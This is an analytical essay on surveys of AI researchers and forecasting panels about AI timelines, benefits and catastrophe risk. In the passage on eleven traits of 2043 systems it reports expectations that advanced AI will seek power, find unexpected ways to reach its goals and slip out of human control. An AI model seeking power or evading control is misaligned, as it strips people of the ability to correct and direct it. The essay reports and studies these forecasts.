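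The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% and the mean was 9%. One respondent in ten put it at 25% or more. The mean was down from 14% in 2022, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%. Answers to more direct questions about extinction hardly changed over the same period, so these declines are weak evidence that researchers were growing calmer.

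A newer but much weaker survey asked a similar question about AI in general. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. 48.5% expected a good long-run effect on humanity, 19.4% a somewhat negative one and 9.7% an extremely negative one. Respondents could give only one answer, so they couldn't express both hope and fear. With only 103 answers, the 48.5% could easily be off by ten points by chance.

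### What they expect soon after HLMI

Grace and colleagues also asked respondents about the argument that an intelligence explosion could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent thought the argument was about as likely to be right as wrong.

The typical respondent expected HLMI to bring much faster technological progress eventually, but probably not right away. The median respondent saw a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty years.

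These medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between the last two surveys. Over the same period, the date by which respondents gave HLMI an even chance of arriving moved 13 years earlier. Respondents seem to have changed their minds much more about when HLMI would arrive than about what would follow.

### Which harms worry them

In its last two surveys, AI Impacts asked how much concern various AI scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The table shows the percentage of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Portfolio gives a single range, 69–72%, for three of the scenarios in 2024.

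| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% | 83% |
| Large-scale manipulation of public opinion | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

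Fewer respondents were as concerned about AI itself going wrong. In 2024, 46% felt substantial or extreme concern about a powerful AI with badly set goals, and 43% about AI causing a catastrophe. The most widely shared concerns mostly involve people misusing AI or benefiting unequally from it, and several of these harms have already begun.

Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may worry people because it is likely, because it would be disastrous, or both, and that the answers don't show which. The table therefore doesn't rank the scenarios by severity alone. Deepfakes are already common, so a respondent could rate them above a loss of control that they considered far worse but unlikely. The question also doesn't assume HLMI, so someone who expects it within ten years would have a very different thirty years in mind from someone who expects it next century.

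Portfolio cites a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk when asked an open-ended question about their main worry. This is compatible with the AI Impacts results, because a person may see a 5% or 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something happening now.

Respondents in 2023 also judged how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Most (82.3%) thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, and 69.1% that they would often behave in ways that surprise people. The median respondent considered only one trait, "take actions to attain power", less likely than not. Unpredictability and power-seeking both bear directly on loss of control.

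### The question about extinction or disempowerment

The best-known question in the series is about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI Impacts has used three versions, which name different causes or periods, and each respondent saw only one. Grace and colleagues report these answers for 2023.

| Cause named in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
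|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second version describes one way AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. The first includes that way and all others, such as a war fought with AI-designed weapons, so its answers should be at least as high. They were lower, by more than chance would easily explain in groups of this size. Perhaps a specific cause seems more probable because it is easier to imagine. This inconsistency is a reason to put little trust in the exact figure from any one version. The rough size of the answers seems more reliable, since all three medians were 5% or 10%.

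The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. If ten respondents answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 70%, the median would be 5% and the mean 16.3%. The two highest answers would account for nearly three quarters of the mean. If the highest answer were 99% instead of 70%, the mean would rise to 19.2% and the median would stay at 5%.

The median and the mean can both be useful. The median is the middle researcher's answer, and the mean is the probability a reader would reach by trusting every respondent equally. A newspaper that reports a 5% chance and one that reports a 16% chance may be describing the same answers, the first using the median and the second the mean.

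Portfolio reports that in December 2024 the mean for the first version was 18.3% and the median was 10%. The median had doubled in about a year, but the mean had risen by only about two points. This can happen because people tend to give round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10% and few are in between. In 2023, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, depending on the version. In 2024, across all three versions, 51% did. When the share is this close to half, a small change in opinion, or in who replies, can move the median from 5% to 10%.

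The mean across all three versions shows the trend better. It was 18.2% in 2024, up from about 16.6% in 2023 by the same calculation, so concern seems to have grown somewhat but not nearly doubled. Of the 2024 respondents, 26% put the chance at 25% or more.

These figures are often quoted as the chance that AI will kill everyone, which is wrong. "Severe disempowerment" could describe a world in which people are alive but have permanently lost control of their future. AI Impacts chose the broad wording because it wanted to include any outcome that amounts to the end of humanity's prospects, and it concedes that nobody can tell from the answers how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. Some respondents wrote in that they had other disasters in mind. (LEAP avoids this difficulty by defining a catastrophe by the number of deaths.)

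Researchers who see a real chance of disaster do not necessarily want AI progress to slow down. Portfolio reports that when respondents were asked in 2024 what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity, 34% chose faster than the current speed, 29% the current speed and 34% slower. They agreed more about AI safety research, which 72% wanted society to prioritize more.

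### All tasks by 2042, all occupations by 2098

Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and the probability that HLMI will arrive by that year. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and then averages the curves. The headline date is the year when the average curve reaches 50%, which may differ from the date a typical respondent would give. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, notes that fitting the curves and averaging them both involve judgement calls.

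AI Impacts also asks some respondents when machines will be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The dates in the table come from Grace and colleagues for the first three rounds and from Portfolio for 2024.

| Year with a 50% chance | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task (HLMI) | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 | 2042 |
| Machines can do every occupation | After 2120 | 2164 | 2116 | 2098 |

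This is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too, or very nearly. Yet in 2024 the date forecast for occupations was still 56 years later than the date for tasks.

Grace and colleagues say they do not know why, but they suggest several possible reasons. Before the question about all occupations, they asked respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and which existing job would be among the last to go. Thinking about real jobs may have reminded respondents of obstacles to automation. The word "occupation" may also suggest physical work more strongly than "task" does. Some respondents may have imagined firms replacing their workers, although the instructions told them to consider only whether machines could do the work.

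Respondents most often named a job in computing or mathematics as the last to be automated, ahead of jobs in science, health care and management. Surgeons or teachers might have answered differently, because people know the hard parts of their own work best. The later date may partly reflect that familiarity.

Forecasts for HLMI depended heavily on the form of the question. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for years ("In how many years will the chance be 50%?") and the other half for probabilities ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). On average, respondents asked for years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 17 years, while those asked for probabilities gave it a 50% chance within 34. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

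If respondents expect machines to do every task decades before they can do every job, many of them are probably not picturing HLMI as AI Impacts defined it. When asked about HLMI's long-run effect, some may have rated a strong AI that still leaves plenty of work for people. Their answers would then be weaker evidence of what they expect from a world in which human labour has lost its value.

### Who did not answer

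When 85% or 90% of the people invited do not reply, their views could in principle be quite different from those of the people who do. A reader of Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that this had happened, arguing that many AI researchers are not much concerned about AI's risks and may never have opened the survey. Others criticized the headlines about a 5% chance of extinction, as in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

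Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly altered version of the extinction question to people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject. Their average answer was 50.5%, about three times the average among AI researchers in 2023. The altered wording and later date may explain some of the difference, but the audience's existing interest very likely explains more.

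AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size, since one review of earlier surveys suggested that about 10% was normal for invitation lists of more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025, by O'Donovan and colleagues, got 4%. It also argues that few people could have quit in protest at the extinction questions, because 95% of those who answered any questions reached the end. Even if everyone who quit had been among the least worried, the median would still have been 5%.

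The best of the replies is that respondents who told Grace and colleagues they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey to warn the world about AI. Only 10.3% of respondents said the topic was a particular interest, so the small community of AI safety researchers can't have produced the result by answering in large numbers.

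This is fairly good evidence that worried people were not especially likely to take part, but weaker evidence that dismissive people were not especially likely to stay away. A researcher who thinks speculation about distant machines is a waste of time might decline a survey on "the future of AI progress" without learning that it mentions extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined say why, and two of the twelve who did so objected to the likely consequences of such research, but twelve answers are too few to show much.

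The surveys also have smaller biases, which don't all skew the results in the same direction. In 2023 women responded at about two thirds of the average rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. People who took their first degree in Asia also responded less often, and they gave higher risks and earlier dates, so correcting for their lower response rate would raise the overall risk estimates and bring the dates forward. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve, a bias that would remain even if everyone responded.

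A median of exactly 5% or 10% for the whole field is less certain than the sample size suggests. But most respondents saw at least a 5% chance of disaster, and that view could be rare in the field only if people who held it were much more likely to respond. Nonresponse bias is a somewhat greater concern for the 2024 round, because its response rate was lower and the detailed checks cover the 2023 round.

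### The missing frontier-lab researchers

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, but the companies building the most advanced models have been publishing less at the venues it uses. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the last round therefore think these companies' staff are probably underrepresented. Those staff may have seen unreleased systems, and they also have careers and money at stake.

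Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier companies in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. If that holds more widely, a survey with few company staff probably understates how much acceleration the whole field expects. There was broader agreement about the danger, with 20 of the 25 naming the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks.

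Individual employees have given some very high estimates of the risk. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes video interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at no less than 10%, which he called absurdly high. But the interviews are poor evidence about the average employee, because Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and mostly people with something to say agreed to appear. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams were also overrepresented.

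### What a researcher's guess is worth

Grace and colleagues admit that, as far as they know, their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. Answers to the same question also vary so much that most of them must be very inaccurate. An average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, but only if the errors mostly cancel out, which they don't if everyone overestimates the same thing.

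Small probabilities are especially hard to measure in a survey. In a 2023 study that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and others asked college graduates about the risk of extinction from AI in different ways. When the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, the answers were lower by a factor of nearly a million. So someone who writes "5%" may just mean "very unlikely".

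AI Impacts doubts that this explains its results. A person who meant one in a million but felt obliged to enter a whole number would presumably write 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10%, 20% or 50%, which are hard to read as slips for tiny numbers. People who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher answers, although one might expect more thought to correct a simple confusion. These are good reasons to think that most respondents meant a risk of whole percentage points, but they don't show that the respondents were right.

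Grace defends the survey on more limited grounds. The answers show that some people who work in AI are worried about it, though people have often assumed that none are. Governments also have to act on some guess about AI's effects, even an unstated one, and the guesses of many informed people may be better than those of the official in charge. She treats the figures as rough estimates and a reason to study the question more closely.

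### An older survey of language-processing researchers

For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced systems like ChatGPT, whether they agreed with a series of statements. They ran the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT was released. At first sight, the results look similar to those of AI Impacts. 73% of respondents agreed that automation through AI could plausibly change society this century at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, and 36% agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

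The word "plausibly" makes these answers hard to compare with probabilities. One person might call a 2% chance plausible and another might require 30%, so the 36% could include people with very different beliefs. The catastrophe statement is narrower than AI Impacts' general question because it covers only disasters that result from an AI system's decisions, which leaves out a person who uses AI to design a virus. It is also wider, because a nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people without ending humanity or permanently taking away its control over its future. A respondent could therefore accept the statement and still put the chance of extinction or disempowerment close to zero.

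## A standing panel's forecasts: overall effect, health, length of life and happiness

AI Impacts makes a new mailing list for each survey, so results may change between rounds partly because different people replied. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of people who have agreed to answer repeatedly. Its organisers also ask about things that statisticians already count, such as deaths from malaria, and often ask for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

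### Who sits on the panel

Murphy and colleagues tried to recruit the experts whom policymakers would be most likely to consult. In the first three surveys, all in 2025, 339 experts took part: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Twelve of them had appeared on *Time* magazine's lists of the most influential people in AI. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, for comparison. (Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, is one of the paper's authors.)

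The Forecasting Research Institute aims to run a survey of five or six questions every month, and it finished the tenth in July 2026. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters $1,000, while members of the public get $8 a survey. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each, the median superforecaster 90 and the median member of the public 29. They probably spent longer, because the timer stopped whenever someone left the survey page, even to look up a fact. Panelists also write down their reasons, which the institute calls rationales.

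This is a lot to ask of busy people, and only 280 of the roughly 4,000 experts on Murphy and colleagues' lists, or 7%, completed at least one survey. Most of the other panelists presumably joined on the recommendation of experts who had already been invited. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many worry about AI, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents. Ties were defined broadly and included any work focused on AI safety. Staff of the top AI companies, by contrast, made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of the respondents.

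Murphy and colleagues weighted the answers so that the panel resembled the people they had invited, and the main results hardly changed. This suggests that differences between the two groups in age, sex, ties to effective altruism and the other traits they measured had little effect on those results. Weighting can't correct for a trait they did not measure, such as thinking AI important enough to spend a year forecasting it.

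The different kinds of expert gave similar answers. According to *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the project, only 32 of 408 comparisons between them (8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 5%. This is some evidence against the large gap between academics and company researchers that Field and colleagues' interviews had suggested. But each group is small and few panelists work at the leading companies, so the comparisons could easily have missed a moderate gap.

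### How big a technology AI will be by 2040

In its first survey, and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists how AI's impact on society by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies. It used forecaster Nate Silver's "technological Richter scale", which is roughly logarithmic, like the earthquake scale, so each level represents a multiple of the impact of the level below. Panelists divided 100% among six levels. The table shows the average answers reported for 2026, with the three lowest levels combined.

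| Level | Examples | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7: technology of the month, year or decade | A brand of windshield wipers; the VCR; credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8: technology of the century | Electricity, cars | 35% | 34% |
| 9: technology of the millennium | Agriculture, the wheel, the Industrial Revolution | 24% | 23% |
| 10: an event that alters the fate of the planet | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

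Experts therefore think there is about a two-in-three chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity. The most popular level fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view of how large AI's effects will be, but it fits less well with their expectation that the change will take decades, since the panel was forecasting for 2040.

The heads of AI companies expect more than most of the panel does. Murphy and colleagues quote Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, as saying in August 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution. That would probably be level 10 on Silver's scale, and experts give that level only an 11% chance.

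That 11% matters more than its size suggests. Suppose, for illustration, that each level has ten times the impact of the one below. Level 10 then has a hundred times the impact of level 8 and accounts for about 80% of the impact experts expect on average. Two people who both call AI "the technology of the century" could expect very different impacts if one gives level 10 a 2% chance and the other 20%.

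Some of the rationales from 2025 explain why experts put so much weight on the higher levels. One expert wrote that AI might give ordinary people access to intelligence, as the printing press had given them access to information. Another thought AI differed from steam power and electricity because it would eventually surpass the human mind.

The scale measures only how much AI will matter. An AI that cured most diseases and an AI that wrecked civilisation could both reach level 10. The answers support the expectation that AI's effects will be very large, but they don't show how good or bad panelists expect those effects to be.

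The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times expected AI to matter somewhat more the second time. The average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. It rose much less among members of the public, from 7.18 to 7.25. Superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely level in 2025 and "technology of the century" in 2026.

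The same people answered twice, so this is better evidence of a change of mind than the rise in the AI Impacts figures. But about three quarters of them ended within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose and 11% fell by more than a level. Panelists also had no money at stake, because the institute announced from the start that the question was subjective and it would never decide which level was correct.

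### An even chance of AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The 2026 survey also included a question about AGI, which by LEAP's definition must outperform 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median expert put the chance that it happens by 2039 at 25%, by 2050 at 50%, and by 2065 at 75%. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

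News reports may shorten this to "experts expect AGI by 2050", leaving out the condition. Multiplying the two forecasts gives a chance of about 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance would reach 50% in the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because medians don't combine exactly. The date is also for when the panelists would agree that AGI exists, and most of them might not accept this until some years after it arrives. A footnote in the institute's summary gives a stricter threshold, better than the *top* human performance on most non-physical tasks, but panelists presumably used the main definition.

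AI Impacts' respondents gave an earlier date, 2042, for machines that could do every task, including physical ones. Such machines should be harder to build than LEAP's AGI, so the two groups disagree by more than the eight years between their dates.

There is some evidence that LEAP's panelists underestimate short-run progress. When the survey opened in April 2026, the best AI model could complete software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR's result of about three hours for the Mythos preview came out on 8 May, before the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, based on a late-2025 survey, also concluded that benchmark scores had risen faster than most of the panel expected.

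If panelists make the same mistake over decades, their median date for AGI, 2050, is too late. But programming tests cover only a narrow part of what LEAP's definition requires. The median expert expects AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2030, two decades before AGI, so experts evidently think doing every desk job is much harder than doing a day's programming.

### Disputes over the scenario question

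The institute asked the panel what share of panelists would choose each scenario for 2030, but it first reported the average answers as the chances of those scenarios happening (23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow). Yarrow Bouchard, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake, and the pseudonymous writer titotal explained why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

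Suppose a panelist thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the panelist expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, the panelist still expects 20% of the panel to call progress rapid. These are titotal's figures, and they imply that the best forecast of the vote for "rapid" is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

By the same reasoning, a panelist who forecasts that 23% will vote for "rapid", and who has the same opinion of the panel, would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance.

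Many of the experts probably didn't answer the question as written, so we can't conclude that they meant 4%. The question ran to three and a half pages, most of which described the scenarios, and titotal suspects that many people gave their own probability of rapid progress instead. At least one superforecaster admitted doing this. The 23% is therefore a mixture of answers to different questions, and nobody can now separate them.

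The institute corrected its paper, and *Introducing LEAP* now gives 23% as the forecast share of panelists who will say the world is closest to the rapid scenario. Its researchers also defended the design, arguing that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but the institute can count their votes and reward whoever predicted them best. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still usefully forecast what everyone else will say.

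titotal accepts that some questions need to be scoreable but replies that this one mixes two beliefs, how fast AI will advance and how well the panel will judge it. Asking about each separately would solve the problem. The two sides also agree that the mistake affects one question out of 18 and leaves the paper's main findings standing. It doesn't affect the health forecasts from 2026 either, because for those the panelists assumed a scenario and did not have to say how likely it was.

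Bouchard's other main objection does apply to those forecasts. Even the slow scenario has robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. In a comment on titotal's article, Bouchard pointed out that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable household robot until about mid-2032, and that a Morgan Stanley analyst known for his optimism expected a general-purpose one to take about another decade. If even the slowest scenario is a bold forecast, it may lead respondents to think fast progress is normal.

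The institute told respondents to choose whichever scenario fitted best overall, so a world with less progress than the "slow" scenario describes would still count as slow. Robots are also the hardest part of that scenario to achieve, and the programming it describes seems much closer to being possible. But a panelist who takes the slow scenario literally will include the benefits of some quite capable AI in the "slow" forecast, so the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts understates the difference between rapid progress and none.

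### Fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria

The Forecasting Research Institute's ninth survey, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered catastrophes, cybercrime and authoritarian government. Its tenth, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI. The table gives the experts' median forecasts as the institute reported them.

| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
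|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years (2023) | 85 years | 95 years |
| Average life satisfaction worldwide on a scale from 0 to 10, 2040 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5–5.6 | About 5.5–5.6 |

The slow forecast implies that deaths from the three diseases fall by about 1.5% a year, and the rapid forecast implies that they fall by nearly 6%. Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but their slow and rapid forecasts differed less.

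Many panelists doubted that drugs discovered by AI would matter much in the near term, although better drugs seem an obvious reason for the difference. They wrote that people keep dying of these diseases because of poverty and inadequate health systems. Several thought that AI could save lives by reducing poverty. If that is the main way AI would save lives, the forecast depends on whether poor countries share in the gains from AI. The panel expects rapid AI progress to raise economic growth less in poor countries than in rich ones.

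New drugs also take a long time to reach patients. In 2025 Murphy and colleagues told panelists, as background to a question about drug discovery, that a drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trials to approval. At that rate, a drug that entered trials in 2030 would reach patients around 2040, leaving only about ten years for it to affect the 2050 figure.

Early results for AI-discovered drugs were mixed. A Boston Consulting Group study in the background material found that, by the end of 2023, 80–90% of these molecules had succeeded in the first phase of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with a usual rate of about 40–65%. In the second phase, which begins to test whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, no better than usual. Only 24 molecules had completed the first phase, so these rates may change a great deal.

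The panel disagreed widely about how important AI-discovered drugs would become. The median expert expected them to make up 25% of sales of newly approved US drugs in 2040, but a quarter of the experts expected 10% or less, and another quarter expected at least half. Some of the gap in disease deaths may reflect the more hopeful of these views. But the rationales suggest that many panelists were forecasting the effects of a richer world more than those of better drugs.

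### Living to 95

The forecasts of US life expectancy are easier to compare with the past, because 2023 is halfway between 1946 and 2100. Life expectancy rose by about 13 years from 1946 to 2023. From 2023 to 2100, the median expert expects it to rise by 6 years if AI progress is slow and by 16 if it is rapid, which is only slightly more than the earlier gain.

These figures are for *period* life expectancy, the average age that babies born in a given year would reach if that year's death rates never changed. *Cohort* life expectancy is the average age reached by people born in the same year. *Cohort Life Expectancy is no Longer Rising as Quickly* (Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research, 2025) finds that gains in cohort life expectancy are slowing, whichever of six methods is used. It rose from 62 years for people born in 1900 to 80 for those born in 1938. The researchers expect none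 of the generations born between 1939 and 2000 to live to 100 on average. Even if adult survival improved twice as fast as they predict, the rapid gains of the early twentieth century would not return.

The two measures are not directly comparable, but the demographers' finding suggests that a slow gain of six years is a reasonable starting point. It also shows how much the panel expects of AI in the rapid scenario. Once few children die, most further gains have to come from keeping older people alive, which requires progress against several common diseases at once.

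Even so, the panel is far more cautious than Amodei, who thinks 50 to 100 years of medical progress is possible within a decade. At the pace of gains since 1946, that much progress would add roughly 8 to 17 years of life. The median expert expects a gain near the top of that range, but by 2100. The two views don't quite contradict each other, because new treatments take time to lower death rates, but the panelists would probably have given a higher figure if they had accepted Amodei's estimate.

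Panelists who expected large gains thought AI would help with the main causes of death in ways that most Americans could afford. Some pointed out that people in Monaco and San Marino already live longer, so the United States could gain years by catching up. Many others expected the benefits to go disproportionately to people with high incomes. Life expectancy could average 95 whether everyone gained 16 years or the rich gained 25 and the poor very little.

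### What people would want to be paid to give up AI

Economic statistics miss much of the value of free or cheap services, so economists sometimes ask how much money a person would need to receive to give one up for a while, called their *willingness to accept*. The institute asked panelists to predict the average amount for chatbots among adult users in the United States. The median expert and the median superforecaster both predicted about $450 a month for 2026. If AI progress is rapid, they expect $1,500 a month by 2030.

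In 2019 experiments, people valued search engines at about $17,500 a year, email at $8,400 and digital maps at $3,600. By that standard, AI is now worth more to its users than maps and less than email, and with rapid progress it would be worth about as much as search engines were. The comparison is rough because these studies offer people a series of payments and record which they would accept. The Forecasting Research Institute's series went higher than the one used in 2019, which left more room for very large answers.

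A few large answers can raise an average well above what most people answered. If nine users would each give up AI for $100 a month and a tenth would demand $3,600, the average is $450. Panelists who predicted high values expected a growing minority to depend heavily on AI, while those who predicted low values thought that many casual users would take it up and pull the average down.

The increase from $450 to $1,500 also covers four years in which more people will have built their work around AI, so it can't all be due to rapid progress. And a large payment doesn't prove that AI has made life better. An employee whose boss expects AI-assisted output would need a lot of money to give up their AI assistant, but might still prefer a world in which nobody had one.

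### Better problem-solvers, worse friends

The April and May 2026 survey also covered the effects of AI on people in the United States over the next twenty years. These questions did not assume AGI or any particular scenario. The table shows the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the percentage of each group that gave the answer in the first column.

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
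|---|---|---|---|
| AI's overall effect will be somewhat or very positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

Opinion about difficult decisions was more divided. Most experts (58.3%) thought AI would make people better at them, but only 36.9% of the public agreed, and slightly more (39%) thought people would get worse. Some of the disagreement may come from different interpretations of "better", since a doctor may make better decisions with an AI adviser but worse ones when it is unavailable.

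Experts are about as pessimistic as the public about relationships, though they are more hopeful about nearly everything else. They may be thinking of AI companions. In 2025 the median expert in LEAP predicted that the share of adults who use AI every day for companionship, emotional support or simulated relationships would grow from 6% to 15% by 2030 and to 30% by 2040. This forecast doesn't establish that such use harms friendships, and lonely people may simply be more likely to seek it.

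### Why life satisfaction stays flat

Life satisfaction is the only benefit in the tenth survey for which forecasts hardly changed with the speed of AI progress. The forecasts use the Gallup World Poll, in which people rate their lives from 0 to 10, where 10 is the best possible life for them. The world average was 5.44 in 2025. No group's median forecast was above 6.1 in any scenario, even though the median expert expects rapid progress to raise economic growth in advanced economies to 5% in 2050, more than twice the recent rate.

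Panelists most often justified this by citing the measure's history. The average has barely moved in more than a decade, even through the COVID-19 pandemic and a period of high inflation. Several panelists also mentioned the 2008 financial crisis. This history is a good reason to expect little change in an ordinary future, but a weaker one in the rapid scenario, because none of those events resembles a world in which AI can do most cognitive work. Forecasters who start from a flat trend may also adjust it too little when imagining an extraordinary future.

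Other panelists gave reasons that have more to do with AI. Some expected the new wealth to go to relatively few people, which would do little to raise the world average. Another worry in the rationales was a "crisis in human purpose", in which people would be richer but have less reason to feel useful. On this view, the forecast stays flat because a gain and a loss offset each other. A forecast of 5.5 could therefore come from someone who expects AI to change nothing or from someone who expects it to cure diseases but take away satisfying work.

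The ladder may also miss improvements, because people judge their lives against the best life they can imagine for themselves. If that imagined life improves too, people could gain ten years of life and still give Gallup the same answer. For example, if AI makes a healthy life of 95 years seem normal, a person who expects only 85 may choose a lower step than someone with the same prospects would today.

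## How much more harm forecasters expect if AI advances fast

The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panel about the dangers of AI in the panel's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, a month before it asked the same panel about the benefits. On several questions, panelists again made separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the rapid scenario, AI can do more and people have had less time to prepare for it. Either change could make AI more dangerous, and the gap between the forecasts does not show how much each contributes to the extra harm.

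### Five times the risk of catastrophe, or twelve

LEAP counts a disaster as a global catastrophe if, within five years, it kills more than a tenth of the people alive at the start. Today that would be over 800 million people. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population. The table shows the median expert's chance of an AI-related catastrophe on this scale. The forecasts that assume no scenario come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

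| By the end of | Slow progress | No scenario assumed | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow | Rapid minus slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's summary describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is right for 2050 and 2100 but far too low for 2030. In percentage points, however, the increase is smallest in 2030.

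The ratio of 12.5 is fragile, because 0.08% is 1 in 1,250 and few people can judge odds that small. If the median slow forecast had been 0.2%, or 1 in 500, the ratio for 2030 would have been five as well. Still, the ratio could sensibly be higher at first, because if AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, hardly any system could cause such a disaster before then. AI keeps improving after 2030 in that scenario too, so some of the danger may come later.

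Even the rapid forecasts are low compared with what some people in the industry believe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. In the rapid scenario, LEAP's median expert gives a 5% chance by 2050 of a disaster that most people could survive. AI Impacts' respondents gave medians of 5% or 10% for extinction or permanent disempowerment. That outcome is worse, but it need not involve mass death.

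The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, four leading models gave a median probability of a catastrophe of 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100, with no scenario assumed. Their forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). When each model assumed faster progress, with AI capabilities in March 2027 at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4. The models were presumably trained on much of the human debate, so their forecasts are not an independent check on the panel's. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that some participants at its workshop worried that nobody has validated the use of AI models in place of experts.

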